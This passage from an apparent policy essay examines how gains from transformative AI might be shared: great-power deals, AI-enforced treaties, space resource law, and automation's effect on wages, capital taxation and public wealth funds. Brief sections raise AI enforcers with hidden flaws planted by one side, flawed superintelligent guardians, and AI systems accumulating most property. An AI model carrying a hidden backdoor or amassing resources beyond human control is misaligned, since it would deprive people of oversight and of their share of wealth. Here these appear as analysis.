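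They also think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. That looks doubtful, because companies use much the same chips to develop their most advanced models and to serve ordinary customers. Their argument is also stronger for delaying superintelligence than for dividing the gains. Once a country had a superintelligence it could control, it would have passed most of the dangers of the race and might again be tempted to keep everything.

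### Staying vulnerable on purpose

The powers could also leave their AI projects vulnerable to one another. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power could disable a rival's AI project if it threatened to give that rival a decisive advantage. *AI 2040 Plan A* includes a similar threat to destroy computing hardware. A country that wanted to break away from the agreement would first have to protect its data centres, and its rivals could respond while it did.

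This is the opposite of the strong defences Drexler hopes for, and switching from one to the other would be dangerous unless both sides did it together. Exposure also tempts each side to strike first. Suppose each power would win 65 per cent of the time if it attacked first but only 35 per cent if its rival did, and fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. Each could then expect 52 per cent of the original total by attacking first, and no peaceful split can give both that much.

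These threats work only while each side knows where the other's important machines are. Today's largest data centres are easier to find than a small research group with a much more efficient algorithm, or self-copying factories in the asteroid belt, would be. Moorhouse worries that a power could secretly build what it needed to break away, and he is only somewhat more hopeful than not that such a deal could hold.

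### Could AI systems enforce a treaty?

Governments make their citizens' promises credible by punishing people who break contracts. No institution does this for great powers, partly because any organisation strong enough to restrain them would be worth capturing. Several proposals would have AI systems enforce agreements between these powers, since AI systems might be harder to bribe or frighten than human officials.

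In one version, each power would hand some of its weapons to an AI that had to respond proportionately to any breach. The Soviet Union built a crude forerunner, known as Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. A power could also give an AI the means to damage the power's own industry if the power broke the deal. Moorhouse's most ambitious suggestion is an impartial military force, built jointly by the two powers and commanded by AI systems.

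The powers could also merge some of their institutions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. Each would then lose a lot by leaving. The American states went further when they gave a federal government control of an army. But those states had recently fought a war on the same side, whereas the United States and China would start as rivals.

The hardest part would be checking the AI that enforces the agreement. Engineers can inspect all the numbers that make up an AI model and still not know how it will behave. If the powers trained the model together, one side's engineers might hide a flaw in it, and any tool for finding such flaws would need checking too. More capable AI systems might find new ways to inspect one another, but their owners would first have to trust their reports.

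But the powers would not need to be certain that a deal would hold. In Moorhouse's example, a side with even odds of winning would still prefer an equal split even if it thought the deal had a 45 per cent chance of failing and leaving it with 1 unit. A side with an 80 per cent chance of winning would accept only about a 13 per cent risk of failure. Imperfect inspection might therefore be good enough early on, but not after one side had taken a clear lead. But AI that can design and enforce such a treaty may arrive only when one side is already well ahead.

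Political leaders may also refuse to give weapons to a machine, and with today's AI they would be right. They might feel differently once AI ran most of their armies and factories, because they would already be trusting it with their survival. A treaty could also hand over power gradually, first letting a jointly built AI inspect data centres and allowing it to punish breaches only after years of accurate reports.

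An enforceable treaty might be terrible for everyone outside it. When Spain and Portugal divided the Americas between them, other European powers could ignore the deal. Excluded countries couldn't ignore a treaty enforced by an AI with overwhelming force. If the AI systems obeyed particular leaders, two rulers could divide the world between themselves and keep it permanently.

Other countries would have more influence before any such treaty than after it. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the chip supply chain. They could agree to supply chips and chipmaking machines only in return for a share of the gains for other countries or a right to inspect the enforcer.

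### What existing space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating the Moon or any other part of outer space by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use or occupation. Governments also have to authorise and supervise what their companies do there. But the treaty created no court or police force to apply these rules, as Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) points out. A country can also leave with a year's notice.

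The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further, calling the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and requiring its members to set up an international system for sharing them once mining became feasible. The biggest space powers did not join, according to *Space governance*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Some countries have written their own rules instead. A 2015 American law lets US citizens and companies own and sell resources they extract in space, though it disclaims any American sovereignty there. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws to attract space-mining companies, and the Emirates' law also protects foreign firms with a subsidiary in the country.

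In October 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space. The Accords state that extracting resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation. *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026) reports that 70 countries had signed by July 2026. The principles are not legally binding and apply only to governments' civil activities, not to companies or military missions. China and Russia are planning a lunar research station with its own rules.

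The United Nations is trying to find principles that both groups can accept. The Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports that countries in the UN working group on space resources broadly agreed on peaceful use and on the ban on appropriation. The group's chair, Steven Freeland, said in April 2026 that it was aiming for consensus by 2027 (UN transcript, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*). Freeland has since combined the earlier drafts into a single text. Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026) reports that the group planned six meetings on it before April 2027, beginning on 24 September. The principles will not be binding, but Ünüvar thinks they could become the foundation of international law on space resources.

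### Who owns an asteroid, or the sunlight?

Supporters of space mining often compare it to fishing. No country owns the high seas, but a crew that catches a fish there owns the fish. By the same reasoning, a company could own the ice it dug out of the Moon without owning the crater.

The comparison works less well for larger projects. A company that took apart a whole asteroid would own all of its material, even though nobody is allowed to own the asteroid itself. Fishing a species to extinction would raise a similar problem, which is why countries agree on catch limits. No treaty limits how much can be taken from an asteroid or from Mercury. MacAskill notes that the Outer Space Treaty is unclear about which private uses of resources would violate it.

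Sunlight is an even harder case, because a solar collector captures passing light instead of digging something up. That light might otherwise have reached somebody else's collector. One country could argue that a permanent ring of collectors occupies a region of space and therefore breaks the treaty. The ring's owner could reply that every satellite occupies an orbit and nobody calls that appropriation. An international agency coordinates radio frequencies and some satellite positions to prevent signal interference, but no agency divides up sunlight.

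This hardly matters while satellites use a negligible part of the Sun's output, but a power with self-copying factories could move first and take most of the sunlight before its rivals had agreed that it was breaking any rule. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests getting countries to agree now that the treaty forbids such grabs. He also suggests that they work out a fair way to allocate the resources, in case the ban breaks down once those resources become valuable. Governments could auction rights, for example, or give them to individuals.

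### Rules that expire, and rules for the stars

MacAskill would also like countries to adopt limits that take effect only when they are needed, for instance once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's. Governments might accept such a rule easily because most expect that day to be far off. But a space economy that doubled every year would overtake an unchanging economy on Earth less than seven years after reaching 1 per cent, so officials would need to have the details ready.

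A complete ban on using space resources might give countries time to negotiate. But if the ban lasted until energy use reached the Earth's heat limit, it would bring back the zero-sum competition that abundance was supposed to end.

Countries may find temporary agreements easier to sign than permanent ones. Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under interim agreements. Talks on permanent terms started in 1969, and those terms took effect in 1973. MacAskill thinks other countries were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. The Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, which Moorhouse suggests may have reassured governments that did not know what the continent was worth.

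The drawback is that power may have shifted by the time a deal expires. A country that had become much stronger could demand better terms, and both sides might race to improve their positions before the deal expired. The length of the term also matters, because if output doubled every year, it would grow about a millionfold during a 20-year agreement. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation. Similarly, a space treaty could come up for renewal each time energy use had grown tenfold.

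Rival powers may find it easier to agree about places that nobody can reach yet. MacAskill proposes that new space laws and treaties include a clause requiring international consent to travel beyond the solar system or own anything there. Another version would allow only missions that inspectors had confirmed were scientific. 80,000 Hours argues that governments might give up benefits so far in the future to show goodwill, because they care little about them, but adds that this has not yet been confirmed in practice. The history of the deep seabed suggests that governments can become less generous once the resources look profitable.

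Enforcing an agreement beyond the solar system would be even harder. If settlers in the Andromeda galaxy broke one, people on Earth would not find out for 2.5 million years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guardian. The title refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property and does little else. The guardian would stop a colony from seizing other colonies' resources, wasting its own in a race, or launching probes without a guardian on board. It would also prevent the settlers from causing suffering on a vast scale or, if physics allows it, destroying the universe. The settlers would otherwise govern themselves.

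A flawed guardian could be disastrous, because it would have to be stronger than anyone in its colony. If every colony used the same design and that design had a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault, there would be a 1 per cent chance that all the guardians failed together. With a hundred independent designs, each with the same chance of a fault, complete failure would be almost impossible, but there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one design was faulty. A single lawless colony might then be able to threaten the others. The guardians would also have to watch every large factory, and badly written rules could block moral progress for billions of years. Even the plan's proposers would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only a short list of rules.

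They would delay the first launches until people had thought carefully about those rules. Waiting a century would add little to journeys that take thousands or millions of years. But a government that suspected its rival of preparing a secret launch would have a reason to launch first, so even an agreement to wait would need inspectors both sides trusted.

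## Would the gains reach most people?

An automated economy could make everyone rich, but its income would go first to whoever owned the machines, and most people own very little. If output grew a hundredfold, a small part of it would be enough to end poverty. The harder problem is political, because governments and companies may have less reason to share once they no longer need workers.

### How output can rise while wages fall

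A machine that can replace a worker adds to output, but it also lowers the pay of everyone who competes with it. Income then moves from workers to the owners of land, buildings and anything else that is still scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) calls this transfer zero-sum. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and a fixed stock of land and buildings, and investors add 300 robots, each as productive as a person. The workforce quadruples, and in this example that doubles output.

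| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Workers' pay | 50 | 25 |
| Robot owners' income | 0 | 75 |
| Land and building owners' income | 50 | 100 |

Output doubles and each worker's pay halves. A tax of one-seventh on the owners' 175 would give the workers back the 25 they lost. Before subtracting the cost of the robots, the owners would still have 150, three times as much as they had originally. The tax would make the robots a Pareto improvement, and without it the workers have good reason to oppose them.

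Korinek and Stiglitz compare such a tax to insurance. People who did not yet know whether they would be inventors or workers would want a policy that paid out if machines took their jobs. Nobody sells one, partly because workers would have had to buy it before anyone had thought of AI. By their reasoning, redistribution does what a perfect insurance market would have done.

Damon Binder's $30,000 robot gives an idea of how far pay could fall. If it worked around the clock for five years (43,800 hours), it would cost about 70 cents an hour before power, computing and upkeep. Employers would not pay a person much more than the robot's full hourly cost for work it did equally well, so someone who earns $30 an hour could face a pay cut of well over 90 per cent.

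The ceiling would be higher while the economy was growing fastest. An investor who could earn 60 per cent a year by building factories would want the same return from a robot, so they would have to charge about $2.30 an hour for it. The ceiling applies only to work that customers are happy to leave to machines, which may not include singing or looking after small children.

Cheap robots would also make many goods cheaper, so a low wage might buy more than it does now, but it would not buy more land. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites Matthew Barnett's argument that land and other fixed inputs could take a growing share of income as the supply of everything else grew. Barnett adds that competition with machines, which do not need food, could push wages below what a person needs to survive.

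### One per cent of a hundredfold

The same growth would make it cheap to support everyone. If world output grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the world produces today, or about $14,000 a year for each person, which is much more than most people live on now. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi concludes that a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort, provided that people could still collect it.

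The tax would be small only after output had grown a lot. Paying everyone $14,000 would take half of output once it had doubled, and a tenth once it had reached ten times today's level. At Binder's pace, a hundredfold rise would take 7 to 13 years once the economy had built the right factories, and many people could lose their jobs in the first few years. Even after that rise, giving everyone the life of a wealthy American would take more than a tenth of output.

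Much of the money would also have to cross borders. Rich countries gave about a third of 1 per cent of their national income in official aid in 2024, so a 1 per cent transfer would be about three times as large.

### Who would own the machines?

In rich countries, 60 to 80 per cent of income has historically gone to workers, so people with no savings still share in growth. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that full automation would end this. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. A second tractor is of little use to a farm with one driver, so as owners bought more tractors, the return on tractors fell and drivers' wages rose. If tractors drove themselves,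 the return would no longer fall for lack of drivers, and nearly all income would go to the tractors' owners.

Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of the public shares that households own, while the poorer half hold 1 per cent. These poorer households have about half of their wealth in their homes, and suburban houses are not used to build robots. Small investors also cannot buy into most young AI companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

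Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The American figure is 0.42 before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient to around 0.95, and higher still if the rich kept saving more. High returns would magnify small differences in saving. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth, and one reinvests all of their returns while the other reinvests three-quarters. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the first would be about 13 per cent richer than the second after ten years. At 60 per cent a year, the first would be 2.7 times as rich.

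Another economist, Albrecht (2026), replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that workers' share would fall to zero only in an extreme case, where either machines replace people perfectly in every task or capital keeps growing forever. However many machines already existed, each new one would then have to earn enough to cover its loss of value, perhaps 30 per cent a year for AI hardware, plus the 3 to 5 per cent that savers want.

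By Binder's figures, an automated economy could meet that threshold at first, since it could grow by roughly half each year after replacing worn-out equipment. It could not keep growing that fast forever, because the heat the Earth can shed and the light the Sun gives are both limited. But a halt to growth would not necessarily help workers. If machines could still do their jobs, most of the income would go to the owners of the land and the sunlight.

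Trammell and Patel assume that people will still own the machines. Zvi doubts this, because AI systems allowed to hold property would probably invest better than people and end up with most of it. He also doubts that legal titles would survive such a change. In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit likewise expects people's share of capital to fall to almost nothing, because new kinds of capital would appear quickly and AI systems would understand them first.

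Zvi is less troubled by inequality itself. He would be happy with a thousand times his present wealth even if somebody else owned a galaxy. But he accepts that wealth can buy political power, and a comfortable income is not secure if a few owners can use that power to take it away.

### Can governments tax capital?

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and might give every newborn a grant.

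Albrecht warns that workers could end up paying a tax on capital. Savers who insist on a 5 per cent return after a 50 per cent tax need 10 per cent before it. Nobody builds the machines that would earn less, so the people who would have used them earn lower wages. This is a serious problem at today's returns. At a return of 60 per cent, the same tax would leave 30 per cent, and investors would keep building, though more slowly.

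Capital flight is harder to solve. If two countries had equal amounts of capital and one raised its tax, investors might put all their new money in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that in this case, at a 5 per cent return, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as its neighbour after around a decade. At a 100 per cent return, it would take no more than a year. Today large countries can put pressure on tax havens because havens have small populations and therefore small economies. If robots did the work, a haven's economy might outgrow those of the countries that wanted to punish it.

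A tax on what owners spend would slow growth less, because it does not penalise saving. If owners spent a tenth of the economy's output and reinvested the rest, a 10 per cent tax on their spending would raise 1 per cent of output, enough for the $14,000 payments once output had grown a hundredfold. The tax would leave ownership, and any power that came with it, as concentrated as before.

### Would governments serve people they did not need?

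Drago and Laine argue that states build schools and companies offer good pay largely because they need productive people. If AI did the work, both would earn more by investing in machines. Companies would not need ordinary customers either, because they could sell energy, chips and robots to one another and to governments. Drago and Laine call the lost incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse for their citizens than countries with more varied economies. Binder makes the same comparison and writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

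The record of resource-rich states is mixed. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norwegians are among the richest people in the world, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway has far more resource revenue per person, but it was also a working democracy before it found oil.

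Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a fairer comparison. Both were poor autocracies in the 1970s, and between 1995 and 2014 each received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that rulers base welfare policy on what they believe threatens their survival. Oman's Sultan Qaboos, for example, took power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion and provided generous welfare. If he did so because he feared rebellion, automation could be worse for most people than oil, because a ruler with robot soldiers would have little to fear. Oil states also still need people to work as officials and police, whom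 automation could replace.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They suggest that people who are no longer needed for production could keep some power because they could cause damage, for instance with engineered viruses. Kulveit answers that viruses endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would then have a reason to want fewer people around. His reply is convincing, and a democracy that depended on such threats would be frightening to live in.

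Institutions that already work offer more hope. Timor-Leste has remained democratic since independence in 2002 while drawing most of its budget from an oil fund. But it is small and still relies on its own people to run it, and democracy has not yet been tested in a country that doesn't need its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

Drago and Laine would therefore develop AI that makes workers more productive, and later give everyone control of their own AI systems. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep human labour essential forever is hopeless, because the reward for replacing it would grow as wages rose. This objection does not apply to personal AI systems, because people could earn income from owning them. However, each owner would need enough computing power to compete with large companies.

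### Countries with AI, minerals or neither

Countries that have AI companies could at least tax them. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that other countries could become poorer overall, because AI may reduce the need for both the labour and the raw materials they sell. A government can tax some people in its country to compensate others who lose out, but no institution can do this across borders.

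Mineral exporters have better prospects. Natural resources earn about 5 per cent of world income. If that share held while world output grew a hundredfold, they would earn five times everything the world produces today. Exporters' income would fall only if their share shrank faster than output grew. For example, if the share fell from 5 to 2 per cent while output doubled, their income would drop by a fifth. The money might also not reach the exporting country's population. According to Trammell and Patel, foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

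Countries that mainly sell labour would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines that make their workers more productive. However, the robot's hourly cost would cap the wages of the poorest workers last. Bangladesh's minimum wage for garment workers, set in 2023, is about 50 cents an hour, less than the robot's 70 cents. But at Tesla's reported target price of $20,000, a robot would cost 46 cents an hour before power and upkeep.

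Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a global minimum tax on capital. About 140 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large companies' profits, but in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from its main rules. The United States, which has the most valuable AI companies, had enough influence to get an exemption.

### Public wealth funds

Elon Musk's "universal high income" would need funding. The proposals below differ in who would pay, who could enforce them and how early they would have to start.

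| Proposal | Who pays | Who enforces it | When it has to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | A national government | While shares are still affordable |
| Windfall commitment | An AI company's shareholders | Courts and the company's board | Before huge profits look likely |
| Tax on land and resources | Their owners | The government of the territory | Before owners can block it |
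| Individual rights in space | Whoever would otherwise get there first | Powers that can reach space | Before self-copying factories leave the Earth |

In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the main pipeline, Alaskans amended their constitution to save at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. The resulting fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000. The constitution protects the savings but not the payments. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision.

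Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and saves much of its oil income in a fund worth around $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund a year. The fund owns shares worldwide, so Norwegians would gain from automation even if none of it happened in Norway.

A fund for the whole world could be surprisingly cheap if it started early. If nearly all income went to owners of capital, a fund with 1 per cent of the world's capital would receive about 1 per cent of its output. If the world's productive capital is worth $400 trillion, the figure Forethought's Tom Davidson uses, that stake would cost $4 trillion today. But if the fund paid out everything it earned while all other capital doubled every year, its share would shrink to about 0.03 per cent in five years. If other owners reinvested half their income, the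 fund would have to do the same to keep its share. To still pay out 1 per cent of world output, it would need 2 per cent of all capital, which would cost $8 trillion, or about $1,000 for every person alive. It would also need shares in new private companies, where much of the growth might occur.

Sam Altman proposed an American version in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would hand over 2.5 per cent of their value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. After ten years, the public would have received about 22 per cent of those companies. In October 2025, Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI and taxes on computing among possible responses to severe disruption.

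The American government has started on a much smaller scale. A 2025 law gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 an investment account with $1,000 in it. The deposits would total about $14 billion over four years, or around 0.02 per cent of the value of the American stock market.

### Promises by AI companies

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In one of their examples, the company would give 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. A company whose profits equalled a tenth of world output would owe about 1.8 per cent of world output. That would be about $260 per person today, and if world output grew a hundredfold,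 the total would be almost twice current world output.

A promise to share a windfall is easy for shareholders to accept while the windfall looks unlikely, but most tempting to break once the money is close. OpenAI originally limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that would go to its non-profit parent, which would therefore have received most of a very large windfall. Drago and Laine noted in April 2025 that the company was trying to remove such limits, and it did so that October. The non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions but let the change go ahead.

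The profits might also go to businesses other than the AI companies. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the growth that railways made possible benefited people who shipped goods by rail rather than the railways' owners. If competition made AI cheap, the windfall could go to landowners and power companies that had made no promise to share it.

### Taxes on land and natural resources

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that once machines can replace labour, resources that people cannot make more of, such as land, will eventually limit growth, and their owners will receive the gains. A government could tax those gains without discouraging anyone from producing more. Taxing land, for example, does not reduce the amount of it, and owners cannot move it abroad to avoid the tax.

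Trammell and Patel object that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income, so even a 100 per cent tax on that income would not raise enough to stop inequality from growing. But it would raise enough to end poverty. After a hundredfold expansion, a 20 per cent tax on that income would pay for the $14,000 per person. Natural resources' share of income should also rise as the economy approaches its physical limits, so the tax would raise the most when growth slowed. In space, the scarce resource would be sunlight, which no government has the authority to tax.

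### A share of space for everyone

In 1986 Eric Drexler suggested choosing a day on which everyone alive would receive an equal, permanent and tradeable share of all unclaimed resources in space. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann revive the idea as "Inheritance Day" in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. The division would take nothing from present owners, and because it would happen only once, it would not reward people for having more children. It would also avoid a wasteful race to occupy territory.

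If the Sun's output were divided equally among eight billion people, each would get about 47,500 terawatts, more than 2,000 times what all of humanity uses now. Someone who leased their share to a computing company in return for 1 per cent of the power would still have 24 times humanity's current use, though most of it would have to be used in space.

Few people could judge what such a right was worth. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the 1990s, many quickly sold theirs for cash, and a small group of businessmen later controlled much of the country's industry. Peterson and colleagues would therefore put most of each share in a trust and release it gradually. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to define equal shares, since a metal-rich asteroid and an orbit close to the Sun are valuable for different reasons. Two people can share something fairly if one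 divides it and the other chooses, but this method is hard to extend to eight billion people.

Governments would also have to change or reinterpret the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation. Most importantly, somebody would have to protect the owners. Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky comparing the use of a legal title against a superintelligence to waving a handwritten claim at the sea. A title might be no more useful against a country with self-copying factories, so the powers able to reach space would have to guarantee everyone's shares before one of them could take everything.
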